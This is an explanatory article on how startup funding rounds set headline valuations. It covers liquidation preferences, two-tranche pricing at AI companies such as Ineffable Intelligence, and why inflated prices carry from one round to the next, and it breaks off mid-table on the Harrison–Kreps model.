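# Funding-round valuations and the pressure to grow headline metrics in AI companies before an exit

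## How startups are funded, priced and sold

A funding-round valuation is the value that a private company and its investors assign to the whole business when they agree on a price for new shares. AI startups, like other technology startups, raise much of their money by selling shares, and they do so every year or two, sometimes sooner. Each sale sets a new price, which depends on how fast the company has grown since the last one. Critics argue that this tempts founders to pursue whichever growth figure will raise the next price, and that doing so harms the business they must eventually sell.

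A startup often spends more than it earns for years. Lenders want interest and collateral, and a startup can offer little of either, so it raises money by selling shares.

### Rounds, valuations and classes of share

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2024) describes a funding round as a sale to investors on roughly equal terms over a limited time. The first is usually the seed round, with money from friends, family, wealthy individuals ("angel investors") or small early-stage funds. In the lettered rounds that follow, a Series A commonly goes to a company with its first customers, a Series B to one that is expanding, and a Series C or later to one preparing to list on a stock exchange. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) report in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* that rounds are usually 12 to 24 months apart.

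Take an invented company with 8 million shares. The founders own 6 million of them, and employees and seed investors own the rest. A venture fund agrees to buy 2 million new shares at $10 each, so the company receives $20 million. At the same $10, the 8 million old shares come to $80 million, which is the pre-money valuation. Add the new cash and the total is $100 million, the post-money valuation. The same number comes from multiplying $10 by all 10 million shares:

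post-money valuation = price of the newest share × total number of shares

The fund paid $20 million and now owns 20% of the company. A press release will probably give the post-money figure of $100 million, also called the "headline valuation". Nobody has paid that amount; it is calculated from the price one buyer paid for its share.

Confusing pre-money and post-money valuations is an expensive mistake. In an example from the SEC, an investor offers $250,000 at "a $1 million valuation", which buys 20% of the company if the valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

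The founders still have their 6 million shares, but the round has reduced their stake from 75% of the company to 60%. This is called dilution, and founders accept it because they expect the share price to rise. Suppose that eighteen months later the company sells 2.5 million more shares at $24 each, raising $60 million. There are now 12.5 million shares, which gives a headline valuation of $300 million. The founders' stake has fallen to 48%, but its value on paper has risen from $60 million to $144 million. This is an up-round because the share price rose since the last round. In a flat round the price stays the same, and in a down round it falls.

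Now suppose growth has disappointed, and the company can only raise its $60 million at $6 a share, so it has to issue 10 million new shares. The founders' stake drops to 30%, and its value falls to $36 million. The headline valuation still rises, from $100 million to $120 million, because it includes the new cash. Some companies and investors classify rounds by total valuation, and on a loose reading of that test this round would count as progress. The share price is a better guide to how the existing shareholders fared.

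The calculations so far assume that all shares are alike, which is rarely true. Founders usually hold common stock, while outside investors usually get preferred stock (SEC, 2024). Employees often receive options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price once they have worked at the company for a set period. Preferred stock carries extra rights, the best known of which is the liquidation preference, a right to collect a fixed sum before common stockholders get anything if the company is sold or wound up. Preferred stockholders may also have protection against dilution and a say over major transactions, and they can generally convert their shares into common stock when that would pay more.

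Each round tends to create a new class of preferred stock with its own terms. Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion, and found that they had an average of eight share classes. The post-money formula applies the newest class's price to shares of every class.

### Exits, and the funds that need them

Startup investors mostly have to wait for an exit to sell their shares, whereas investors in a listed company can sell on any trading day. There are two main kinds of exit.

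In a public listing, a company's shares begin to trade on a stock exchange, usually through an initial public offering, or IPO. The venture firm a16z's *IPOs and Beyond* describes how the company hires an investment bank and works with it to present the business to large investors, collect orders and set a price based on demand. A company can also list its existing shares directly or merge with a shell company that is already listed. A "lockup" may prevent early shareholders from selling for a time after the listing.

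The other kind of exit is an acquisition, in which another company buys the startup with cash, its own shares or both, and often keeps the startup's leading people for a period as part of the deal. The SEC's *Exit Strategies and Liquidity* (2024) also covers closure, in which the startup sells its assets, pays its debts and distributes any remainder to shareholders in order of preference.

How long an investor can wait depends on whose money it is. Venture capitalists mostly invest money from limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds, university endowments and other large investors. LPs promise an amount at the start, and the people who run the fund, called general partners, collect most of it during an investment period of three to five years, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025).

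A fund typically has a planned life of about ten years. If some of its companies haven't reached an exit by then, the LPs can agree to extend it by a year or two, after which the general partners try to sell whatever is left, as Coding VC's *Behind the Scenes at a VC Fund, Part 3* explains. The fund therefore has about six years to turn a stake bought in its fourth year into cash, or perhaps eight with an extension.

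General partners charge a yearly management fee of about 2% of the fund and keep about 20% of its profits, known as carried interest. This arrangement is called "2 and 20". Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* (2025), which draws on some 2,000 private funds that use the firm's software, found that 2% and 20% were still the median terms in venture capital. For a fund of $100 million, the fee is $2 million a year while the fund is investing, however the companies perform. If the investments eventually bring in $300 million, the profit is $200 million (ignoring fees), of which the general partners keep $40 million. They put in only a small part of the fund themselves, with a median commitment of 1.7% according to Carta.

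Limited partners (LPs) such as pension funds need cash, which a rising valuation doesn't give them. They generally have no right to withdraw their money early, so they depend on the venture fund to sell its holdings and send them the proceeds. General partners, too, normally receive carried interest only on realized gains. But they have to raise their next fund long before most of the current one's exits, when much of what they can show LPs is the paper value of companies they haven't sold.

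Venture returns are also very uneven. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, points out in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Taming Unicorns* (2021) that venture capitalists expect modest or negative returns from most of their companies and rely on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest. For a fund with thirty companies, the loss is about the same whether a company collapses publicly or never finds a market, though a founder with only one company is unlikely to see it that way.

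### A private price and a market price

A listed company's share price moves all day as many investors buy when they think it is too low and sell when they think it is too high. A private company's price comes from a single negotiation every year or so and stays fixed until the next one.

Startup shares trade little before an exit because US rules restrict the resale of private shares and companies add limits of their own. Companies usually have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares themselves when a holder finds a buyer. Many also let directors and managers sell some of their stock while preventing a wider market from forming, a practice that Wansley calls selective liquidity.

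Investors who doubt a startup's valuation have even fewer ways to act on their view than those who want to buy. In a public market they can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. The columnist Levine (2025) observed in *Bet on or Against the Unicorns* that private startups have hardly any shares to borrow. Someone who thinks a startup is worth half its headline valuation can do little more than decline to invest.

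In a funding round, the most optimistic investor can set the price. Suppose ten funds value the same company at between $60 million and $140 million, with an average of $100 million. In a public market, the low estimates would pull the price down. In a funding round, the founder needs only one fund to agree, and may well choose the one with the $140 million estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is likely to be the one who has overestimated the most. Wansley adds that the funds that declined have little reason to explain why in public, since they can't profit from their doubts and want to stay on good terms with founders. Experienced bidders can bid lower to allow for the winner's curse, so the effect may be smaller than the example suggests, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

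Private companies are generally impossible to bet against, but by the summer of 2026 cryptocurrency exchanges had created a partial exception. Several had begun to offer "pre-IPO perpetual futures", contracts without an expiry date that track what a private company might be worth. Coin Insider reported that Coinbase users outside the United States could bet on a fall as well as a rise. Billions of dollars went into such contracts, according to Howcroft in *Crypto exchanges cash in on SpaceX frenzy with pre-IPO derivatives*. Basar (2026) notes in *Coinbase & Kraken Add to Pre-IPO Perpetual Futures* that they give the holder no shares and no claim on the company. Doubters can now profit from being right about a very famous company, but its founder can still take the highest bid in the next funding round.

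A fund that is about to invest in a private company can ask for its accounts and question its managers. Everyone else sees what the company chooses to announce, because private companies have few of the reporting duties of listed ones. Pollman's *Private Company Lies* (2021) describes the largest private companies as growing up amid "extreme information asymmetry", with relatively light enforcement against securities fraud. Jones's *Untamed Unicorns* links a string of startup scandals to this lack of disclosure and market discipline. Platt's *Unicorniphobia* (2022) accepts that private companies escape much of the scrutiny that listed ones face, but disputes that this makes unicorns a distinct danger to society.

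### The argument in five premises

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley made most of the case against this system in *On the Road to Recap* (2016), an essay on the blog Above the Crowd. He wrote that money had been easy to raise, investors had favoured growth over profit, and startups were spending so much that they had to keep raising more. Few were reaching an exit, and everyone involved dreaded a down round. Gurley was writing about an earlier generation of startups, and he was an investor with stakes of his own. His reasoning applies to AI companies if five premises hold, all of which are disputed.

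1. A headline valuation is not the company's worth. It takes a price that a few bidders set for the newest preferred shares and applies it to shares with weaker rights. On the other side, somebody did pay that price with real money after looking at the books. Gornall and Strebulaev, who regard the equation of price and worth as a mistake, concede that many finance professionals make it.

2. The next round's price depends on reported growth. A company without profits gives investors little else to measure, so they look at how quickly it is adding customers or revenue, usually some form of annualised revenue. Sceptics reply that investors also judge the founders, the technology and the size of the market, and that a professional with access to the accounts needn't believe the publicised number.

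3. Rivals' fundraising forces a founder to raise. A competitor with more cash can charge less and hire faster. Gurley described the lesson that founders had absorbed: since the competition can get capital too, raise as much as possible as fast as possible. But a company that covers its own costs doesn't have to ask anyone for money, and Gurley's advice to founders was to consider exactly that.

4. Exits are rare, so the next round is the reward in view. A round brings cash and a higher paper fortune, and for some founders a chance to sell a few shares. An acquisition or listing may be years off, if it comes at all. The difficulty is that scarcity comes and goes. Gurley contrasted 1999, when record valuations came with record listings, with 2015, when valuations soared and listings dwindled. Some founders also stay private because they prefer to, which is a different thing from having no way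 out.

5. Founders therefore push reported growth and spending past the point that serves the company's long-run value. This is where the other four lead, and it is the hardest to establish, because reckless spending and a sensible gamble can look identical from outside. Say a company would be worth $100 million if it grew steadily. Its founder spends everything on rapid expansion instead, with a 10% chance of building a business worth $1.5 billion and a 90% chance of ending with nothing. On average that gamble is worth $150 million, so it beats caution even though it usually fails. Cut the chance of success to 5% and the average is $75 million, and the critics are right. A single bankruptcy is no help in telling the two cases apart, and neither is a single triumph.

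## What a headline valuation measures

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a company. The shares are preferred stock with a $100 million liquidation preference, so when the company is sold, the investor can take either the first $100 million of the proceeds or a tenth of the total. Suppose the company will sell for either $1 billion or $100 million, with equal odds, and ignore any interest the money could have earned before the sale.

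In the good case, the company sells for $1 billion and the investor's tenth is $100 million. In the bad case, it sells for $100 million and the investor receives all of it through the liquidation preference. The investor gets $100 million either way, so $100 million was a fair price for the stake. But that price implies a headline valuation of $1 billion, while the company will sell for $550 million on average.

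The gap comes from the other shareholders' stake. The post-money formula values their nine-tenths of the company at $900 million, but they will get either $900 million or nothing, which averages $450 million. If there are 100 million shares in all, the investor paid $10 for each new share, and a founder's share is worth $5.

Nobody in this example lied or overpaid. Without the preference, the investor's 10% stake would return either $100 million or $10 million, so it would be worth $55 million, and the headline valuation would be $550 million. The investor paid the other $45 million for the preference. Only the investor's shares have that protection, but the formula values the other 90 million shares at the same price.

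### Working back from the price

Real companies have more than two possible futures, and several classes of preferred stock compete for the proceeds. Gornall and Strebulaev deal with this by using option pricing, the mathematics that traders use to value a right to buy or sell something later. The right to convert preferred stock into common stock is one of these. If an investor puts in an amount I at a headline valuation of P, and the company is later acquired for X, then in the simplest case:

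payout = the larger of (I ÷ P) × X and the smaller of I and X

The first amount is what the investor gets by converting to common stock. The second is the preference, which can't exceed what the buyer paid.

Traders usually start from the value of an asset and work out what an option on it is worth. Gornall and Strebulaev go the other way. They know what the newest investors paid for their option-like shares, and they look for the company value that would have made this a fair price:

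I = average of (payout × e^(−rT))

T is the time until the exit and r is the risk-free interest rate, so the last factor discounts later payouts more. The average covers all the exits the model allows, each weighted as in standard option pricing. The company value that solves the equation is the paper's "fair value".

To generate those exits, the model assumes that the company's value moves at random with a volatility of 90% a year. For comparison, Nasdaq companies worth more than $1 billion had a volatility of about 32% between 2011 and 2016. The exit comes after four years on average. A company worth $1 billion at that point has a 65% chance of exiting through an IPO and is otherwise acquired. The type of exit matters because preferred stock usually has to convert into common stock in a sufficiently large IPO and loses its preference.

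The contract terms came from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out the rights of each class of a company's shares. Lawyers and law students helped code the terms. Gornall and Strebulaev found 156 American unicorns that met their criteria and dropped 21 because a filing was missing or lacked essential information, such as the share price.

"Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality" prices an imaginary company before valuing real ones. The company raises $100 million at a headline valuation of $1 billion, having earlier raised $50 million. With ordinary terms, its fair value is $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% above fair value. The paper then changes the newest investor's terms one at a time.

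| Newest investor's terms | Effect | Headline above fair value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference | Money back first in an acquisition, level with earlier investors | 30% |
| Seniority | Money back before earlier investors get theirs | 36% |
| 1.25× preference | 1.25 times the money back | 42% |
| 2× preference | Twice the money back | 94% |
| Uncapped participation | Money back, plus a share of what remains | 53% |
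| Veto on conversion | Can keep the preference in an IPO below the price paid | 55% |
| IPO ratchet at 1× | Extra shares in a low-priced IPO, enough to break even | 56% |
| IPO ratchet at 1.25× | Extra shares, enough for a 25% gain | 75% |

About seven points of the 30% come from the formula counting shares that the company has set aside for future employees but hasn't issued, rather than from preferences.

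The overstatement also depends on the size of the round. It falls to 14% if the newest investor puts in $400 million instead of $100 million, and rises to 44% if the investor puts in only $10 million. An investor who has just put $400 million into a company probably believes it is worth at least that much. A $10 million investment implies a much lower minimum value, and the preference is easier to pay in full.

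### The 135 unicorns

In the version published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2020, Gornall and Strebulaev report that headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value. For 14 companies, the headline was more than double the fair value. When they corrected for the terms, 65 of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion and lost their unicorn status. The gap was larger for common stock, with the newest share price 56% above the value of a common share.

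(An overstatement of 48% doesn't mean that 48% of the headline was air. It means that a company with a $1.48 billion headline had a fair value of $1 billion, or about two-thirds of the announced figure.)

Strong protections were fairly common. The newest investors were senior to all other shareholders in 30% of the companies, had a veto over low-priced IPOs in 24%, and were guaranteed a return in an IPO in 15%. The amount of overstatement varied a great deal between companies. In the 2017 working paper, Uber's valuation was overstated by 12% and Snap's by only 5%. Snap had sold its investors preferred stock with no liquidation preference, which made it effectively common stock.

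The working paper also compares shareholders' losses in an acquisition and an IPO at a quarter of the headline valuation. In an acquisition, the newest investors in the median company would get all their money back, while a common share would fetch 91% less than they had paid per share. In an IPO, the newest investors' median loss would be 70%, close to the 76% for common stock, because most of them would have to convert their preferred shares to common.

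Wish, an online shop, had a headline valuation of about $3.7 billion in 2015. If someone had then bought it for $750 million, the preferred stockholders would have got their money back and the common stockholders would have received nothing.

### Square and its ratchet

The paper's main example is the payments company Square, which raised $150 million in October 2014 by selling 9.7 million Series E shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by Square's roughly 388 million shares of all kinds, including options, gives the headline valuation of $6 billion.

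In an acquisition, the Series E investors would get at least $15.46 a share before anyone else was paid. In an IPO, they would get at least $18.56 a share under an IPO ratchet that guaranteed them a 20% gain. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that a common share was worth $5.62 at the time and the whole company $2.2 billion, which would make the headline valuation 171% too high.

Square went public in November 2015 at $9 a share, 42% below the Series E price. The Series E investors were owed $18.56 for each share they held, so each one converted into about 2.06 ordinary shares. The extra shares were worth $93 million and reduced every other shareholder's portion of the company.

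Excluding the new money from the IPO, the stock market valued Square at $2.66 billion, far closer to the model's estimate than to the headline valuation. That supports the model, but Square's prospects could have changed a good deal in the thirteen months since the funding round. The ratchet payment is firmer evidence against the headline figure. Series E shares paid out about twice as much as common shares on the same day, so multiplying the Series E price by the total number of shares can't have given the company's value.

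Investor protections can also help a company's headline valuation rise while its fair value falls. SpaceX sold shares at $3.00 in March 2007 and at $3.88 in August 2008, after failed launches and during a financial crisis. Its headline valuation rose by 36%, but it had promised the 2008 investors twice their money back, ahead of everyone else, if the company was sold. By the model's estimate, its fair value had fallen by 67%. Gornall and Strebulaev don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since generous terms may have been the only way to raise money in 2008. The private-jet company JetSmarter tied its terms directly to its valuation, promising new investors 25% more shares when they converted unless the valuation doubled within two years.

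When technology valuations slumped in 2022, the lender Klarna accepted a valuation 85% below its previous one. Heeter and Woo reported in *Startups Avoid Valuation Cuts With 'Up Rounds in Name Only'* that the fitness company Tonal, the delivery app Jokr and the investing app Acorns raised money at headline valuations slightly higher than their previous ones. In return, they guaranteed investors as much as double their money in the worst case. Nobody could tell from the headline valuations alone which of the four companies had lost the most value, although Klarna's round looked the worst.

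Some evidence suggests that companies in trouble offer investors the most generous terms. Of the 135 unicorns, 44 had reached an exit by August 2017. Gornall and Strebulaev sorted these by how the exit compared with the last headline valuation. The average overstatement was 79% in the worst fifth and 43% in the best. This is suggestive at most, because the sample is small and the exits came an average of eighteen months after the last round.

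### How far to trust the estimate

The model needs many assumptions, and its authors tested them by changing one at a time. In the working paper, the median overstatement was 37%. It fell to 34% when they cut volatility from 90% to 50%, and to 30% when they left out unissued employee shares. It was 27% if investors never blocked an IPO that hurt them, and 25% if the company had some debt. The lowest figure, 23%, came from assuming that companies always choose whichever exit suits the common stockholders, which the authors consider unrealistic. Some changes raised the figure, which reached 48% when they assumed that every exit above $1 billion was an IPO and every smaller one an acquisition.

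So no single assumption produces the result, but changing several at once might still shrink it considerably, and the paper doesn't report such combinations. The 48% figure is much less certain than the direction of the error, which seems reliable because preferred stock with extra rights can't be worth less than common stock without them.

Investors in fast-growing companies also object that a liquidation preference hardly matters if the company is going to do very well. Suppose the two possible sale prices in the opening example were instead $2 billion and $100 million, and the good outcome were 95% likely. The fair price for a tenth of the company, with its money-back preference, would then be $195 million. That gives a headline valuation of $1.95 billion, only about 2% above the average sale price of $1.905 billion.

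The model can't account for such optimism. Option pricing weights the possible exits as though companies grew on average at the risk-free rate, which Gornall and Strebulaev set at 2.5%. With a volatility of 90%, the median unicorn in the model loses 85% of its value within five years. These weights are for setting a price, not forecasting, but they make downside protection look valuable. An investor who is nearly certain of success would put little value on that protection and would see the headline valuation as a fair estimate of what the company is worth.

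This objection has some force for ordinary preferences, which are standard in venture contracts, so even an investor who thinks them worthless will get one. It is weaker for ratchets and double-your-money guarantees, because investors have to bargain for those, and an investor who was sure of success would have little reason to do so. Both views can be right about the same round at different times. SpaceX's 2008 guarantee was probably worth a lot when investors asked for it, but it had almost certainly ceased to matter by January 2015, when the company had a headline valuation of $10.5 billion.

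The model's "fair value" assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their shares, and corrects only for the difference between their shares and everyone else's. If those investors were too optimistic or had been deceived, the fair value will be too high as well. Theranos, the blood-testing company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal, had a headline valuation of $10.5 billion in March 2015 and a fair value of $8.0 billion in the working paper.

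The sample ends in early 2017, and the best-known AI companies of 2026 have more bargaining power than most of those unicorns did. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes AI financings in which investors accepted fewer vetoes than usual. In some, investors can block a sale of the company only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. These terms change investors' control, not who gets paid first, and investors keep their veto over low-return sales, where a preference matters most. Still, founders who can refuse a veto can presumably also refuse a ratchet. AI rounds also tend to be large, which reduces the overstatement. The gap due to contract terms may therefore be smaller for a sought-after AI company than the 2020 average suggests.

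### One round at two prices

A founder can also raise the headline valuation without giving anyone extra rights, by selling shares in the same round at different prices.

The invented company above had 8 million shares and raised $20 million from a venture fund at $10 a share, for a headline valuation of $100 million. If the fund had instead bought 1.6 million shares at $10, for $16 million, and another 100,000 at $40 a few days later, for $4 million, the company would have raised the same $20 million. It would then have 9.7 million shares, and its headline valuation at the newest price of $40 would be $388 million.

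The fund paid $20 million for about 17.5% of the company. Dividing the money by the stake gives a blended valuation of about $114 million. Raising the price on a fifth of the money nearly quadrupled the headline valuation but barely changed the overall price the fund paid.

In a report carried by StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Files Not So Confidentially to Go Public* (2026), Marina Temkin describes a practice in which, roughly, the lead investor puts in most of its money at a low valuation and a much smaller part at a high one, and the company announces the high one. Aaru, which simulates people's behaviour for market research, announced a valuation of $1 billion, but its lead investor, Redpoint, had invested at a valuation of $450 million. Serval, which sells an AI helpdesk, announced that it had raised $75 million at a valuation of $1 billion in a round led by Sequoia. Days earlier it had sold shares,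 to Sequoia among others, at a valuation below $400 million.

Starcloud, which wants to put data centres in space, had a wider gap. In March 2026 it announced that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation, led by the venture firm Benchmark and the investment group EQT. According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, Starcloud disclosed some way down the press release that there were two tranches and that Benchmark alone had led the first, but omitted that the first valued the company at $250 million. The second tranche closed within days at more than four times that valuation.

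Other two-price rounds distort much less. In June 2026, Baseten, which runs trained AI models for other companies, was raising $1.5 billion from some investors at an $11 billion valuation and others at $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Baseten is raising $1.5bn at up to $13bn*. Even if nearly all the money came in at the lower price, the higher figure would overstate the blended valuation by no more than about 18%. By November the company was reportedly using two prices again, $26 billion and $30 billion, which are proportionally closer.

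Gimlet Labs, whose software spreads the work of AI models across different makers' chips, raised its round in three tranches, each at a different price. Its press release, VCAOnline's *Now Valued at 3 Billion, Gimlet Labs Raises 300 Million*, gives a single valuation in the title. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* put the new valuation at 16 times the last one recorded by the data firm PitchBook, which implies an earlier valuation of around $190 million. How much of that increase the investors paid for depends on how the $300 million was divided among the three prices.

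### The case of Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI lab founded by the researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion. Sequoia and the venture firm Lightspeed led the financing, which Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) calls Europe's largest seed round. Press reports later described an earlier sale of $11 million in shares at a pre-money valuation of $55 million.

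If all the shares were alike, the first $11 million bought 16.7% of a company worth $66 million after the investment. The next $1.1 billion bought 21.6% of a company worth $5.1 billion and diluted the first stake to 13.1%. Together the two sales raised $1.111 billion for about 34.6% of the company, a blended valuation of about $3.2 billion.

The headline valuation is thus almost 60% above the blended figure, although 99% of the money came in at the higher price. The gap is this large because the first 1% of the money bought more than a third of the shares sold. That stake cost $11 million and was worth about $667 million at the headline price.

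Whether $3.2 billion is the right number depends on which sales a fund joined and how far apart they were. For a fund that took part in both sales in the same proportions, it is the price actually paid. A fund that joined only the second sale invested a great deal of money at the full $5.1 billion valuation. A new lab with a famous founder might be worth $66 million before it has a team or a plan and far more once it has both, in which case these were two separate rounds. If only days passed and little changed, the first price is hard to explain except as a discount for favoured investors.

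The blended figure averages what investors paid for their shares, so it isn't a fair value either. If those shares carry preferences, the figure still needs the correction from the first half of this section.

### The "Sequoia scam"

In early summer 2026, Brendan Foody, co-founder of the AI talent company Mercor, complained on X about two-price rounds, which he called the "sequoia scam". He wrote that he had seen half a dozen rounds in six months where Sequoia invested in two tranches and "everyone pretends they only did the higher valuation". He said that founders then misrepresented the price to employees and used it to sell shares to angel investors.

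Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that he had seen some of this behaviour but the name was unfair. He wrote that it had happened about five times in his seven years at the firm, usually when other investors were willing to pay several times what Sequoia would for a popular AI company. StrictlyVC quotes him as saying that Sequoia then tried to "decouple the company-building relationship with our partner from the capital". This means that Sequoia invests at its own lower price and provides a partner's help, while the founder raises money from other investors at the higher price.

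The two accounts describe different deals. If outsiders who know about the cheap tranche choose to pay the high price, somebody does value the company at that level, and the headline valuation is no worse than in any other round won by the most optimistic bidder. If the lead investor buys most of the expensive shares, outsiders learn very little from the high price, because the lead's cheap shares offset the extra cost. If outsiders pay the high price because they believe Sequoia did, Foody is right to call it deceptive.

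They also disagree about how often this happens. Half a dozen Sequoia rounds in six months is hard to reconcile with five in seven years. Newcomer found the practice spreading well beyond one firm. Weston Moyer of MVP Ventures estimated that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months had two valuations, and six other early-stage investors gave similar accounts. These are impressions from people who see many fashionable startups, so the share across all venture deals could be much lower.

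A well-known firm could reasonably pay less than other investors, because its name helps a young company hire and find customers, and the lower price compensates it with extra shares. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by Foley & Lardner, a law firm that works on such deals, adds that an AI company's prospects can change within 72 hours, after a strong test result or a surprise contract. Both points could justify two prices, but neither justifies announcing only one. According to the same piece, the higher number is appealing because founders use it to attract staff and customers, and early investors see their holdings marked up before the news is out.

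PoweredByAI's *Mercor's Brendan Foody Calls Out Sequoia Over Dual-Pricing Valuation Tricks* notes that Maguire's reply doesn't address what founders tell people who haven't heard of the cheaper tranche. It also quotes Jason Woo, an appraiser at the accounting firm Armanino, who says that employees' option prices should in theory follow the blended value, so "scam" may be too strong a word. An angel investor who buys at the announced price has no such appraisal to rely on and has to ask what the lead investor paid.

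## Why one round's price supports the next

A headline valuation may be a poor measure of what a company is worth, but the next negotiation starts from it. Investors track the change between rounds with a ratio called the step-up, which the advisory firm Stout calculates like this:

step-up = new pre-money valuation ÷ old post-money valuation

The pre-money figure excludes the new cash, so the ratio follows the share price. The invented company finished its first round with a post-money valuation of $100 million. When it later sold shares at $24, its 10 million existing shares were valued at $240 million, a step-up of 2.4. In the version where growth disappointed and it sold shares at $6, the step-up was 0.6.

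Most startups that raise another round do so at a higher price. According to Crowdfund Insider's *US Venture Capital Ecosystem Reaches $9.4T Market Value, Report Reveals*, about 70% of American rounds in early 2026 were up-rounds, and step-ups averaged 2.2x at Series A and B. The median wait between rounds had shortened to 1.4 years at the seed stage and 1.2 years at Series D and beyond. Down rounds made up 11.4% of rounds in the first quarter, compared with a peak of 22% in 2023, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026).

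The share of down rounds understates how often startups lose value, because it only covers companies that found a buyer for new shares. A startup that last raised in 2021 and would have to halve its price can put off raising, which keeps it out of the count. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* describes valuations outside the top tier as more stale than overpriced. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that companies that last raised in 2021 traded 59.1% below their old price in the secondary market, where holders sell existing shares.

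### What ties one price to the next

Nobody can calculate a young company's value very precisely, so founders and investors start negotiating from the last round's price. A founder who sold shares at $10 and has since doubled revenue can ask for $20 without showing that $10 was right. If the first price was double what it should have been, the second probably will be too. This also gives reported growth great influence over the new price, because growth is the main change since the last round.

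Existing investors gain on paper from a higher price. The fund that paid $20 million for 2 million shares can report a stake of $48 million once somebody else pays $24 a share. Ojjeh (2026) argues in *The Myth of Down Rounds*, a polemic for the Stanford Review, that this helps the fund's managers raise a larger next fund, which brings in larger fees. Barber and Yasuda's *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* supports the first step of that argument, finding that a fund's results so far strongly affect whether its managers can raise another, especially when actual exits back up those results. The effect was greater for managers with weaker reputations, who are presumably the most tempted by a higher price.

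Insiders usually need a new investor to lead an up-round, and that investor would like to pay less. But the fear of missing a winner makes new investors more willing to accept a higher price. Suppose a fund can put $10 million into a company at a valuation of $1 billion, and the company might one day sell for $50 billion. Ignoring later dilution, the stake would then be worth $500 million. At a valuation of $2 billion, it would be worth $250 million, still 25 times the investment, whereas declining to invest would bring in nothing. If the company fails, the fund loses $10 million at either valuation.

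Fear of missing out is a sound reason to pay more for a likely winner, but a fund that reasons only this way will tolerate almost any valuation because it ignores the odds. Suppose the company has a 3% chance of the $50 billion sale and is otherwise worthless. The stake bought at the lower price is then worth $15 million on average, but the stake bought at the higher price is worth only $7.5 million, which is less than it cost.

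### What a down round costs

Preferred stock usually comes with an anti-dilution clause, which gives earlier investors extra shares when the company later sells stock more cheaply. The clause works by lowering the price at which preferred shares convert into common stock. Under the usual weighted-average formula:

new conversion price = old price × (old shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (old shares + shares actually issued)

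The invented company had 10 million shares and raised $60 million by selling 10 million more at $6. At the old price of $10, the same money would have bought 6 million. The first fund's conversion price therefore falls to $10 × (10 + 6) ÷ (10 + 10), or $8, and its 2 million preferred shares now convert into 2.5 million common shares. A harsher clause, the full ratchet, lowers the conversion price to $6. The founders have 6 million shares in every case.

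| Clause | First fund's shares | Founders' stake | First fund's stake | New investor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 30.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Weighted average | 2.5 million | 29.3% | 12.2% | 48.8% |
| Full ratchet | 3.33 million | 28.1% | 15.6% | 46.9% |

A new investor who wants half the company won't accept 46.9%, so under a full ratchet the price has to drop to $5. The investor then gets 12 million shares, the first fund's holding becomes 4 million, and the founders' stake shrinks to 25%.

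The weighted-average clause does far less harm. It reduces the founders' stake by under two percentage points, even if the new investor insists on owning half the company. Most of their loss, the drop from 60% to 30%, comes from the company having to sell so many shares at a low price, which would happen without any clause. Anti-dilution terms are a strong reason to avoid a down round only for companies that agreed to a ratchet.

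A lower share price also does harm that is harder to measure. An employee with options to buy common stock at $4 has no reason to exercise them if a share is now worth $3, and may leave for a company whose options still look valuable. Recruits comparing two offers will notice if one employer's share price has just fallen. Customers may wonder whether the company will survive long enough to honour a long contract.

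Founders accept down rounds when they have no better choice. Down rounds made up 17% of American venture financings in the third quarter of 2023, which TrueBridge Capital, citing PitchBook, called the highest figure in a decade. Companies that had raised at 2021 prices were running out of cash, and the stigma of a down round didn't stop them from accepting lower prices. Founders could delay a cut, or hide one behind generous guarantees as Tonal and Jokr did, but only while they could pay their bills or find a willing investor.

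### Optimists and resellers

Two older theories of the stock market explain how a price can stay too high without anybody lying. Edward Miller proposed the simpler one in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Suppose a hundred investors value a share at $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $100, and each can hold one share. If only ten shares exist, the ten most optimistic investors will own them, and the price will settle at about $91, well above the average estimate of $50.50.

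*Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) summarises Miller's argument that, without short selling, the price reflects only the most optimistic minority. The highest bid in a funding round does much the same. The price also rises with disagreement. If the hundred estimates had the same average but a fifth of the spread, the price would be about $59. The theory fits AI startups rather well because investors tend to disagree about new technology, and a funding round offers a small slice of a company to many potential buyers.

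Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006) support Miller with evidence from listed companies. In *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, they found significant overvaluation where investors disagreed and short selling was difficult, but no systematic overvaluation where either condition was missing. A rival theory, discussed by Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, predicts that disagreement lowers prices because investors treat it as a sign of risk. But it assumes unrestricted short selling, and shares in private companies can't be freely sold short.

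In Miller's model, investors buy because they like the company. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that investors may pay more for a share than even the most optimistic of them thinks it is worth. Harrison and Kreps call it speculation when the right to resell a share makes investors willing to pay more for it than they would if they had to hold it forever.

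Their example has a share that pays either $1 or nothing in each period, and future money loses a quarter of its value with each period of waiting. Two groups of investors see the same information and read it differently:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a payment after a period without one | 1/2 | 1/3 |
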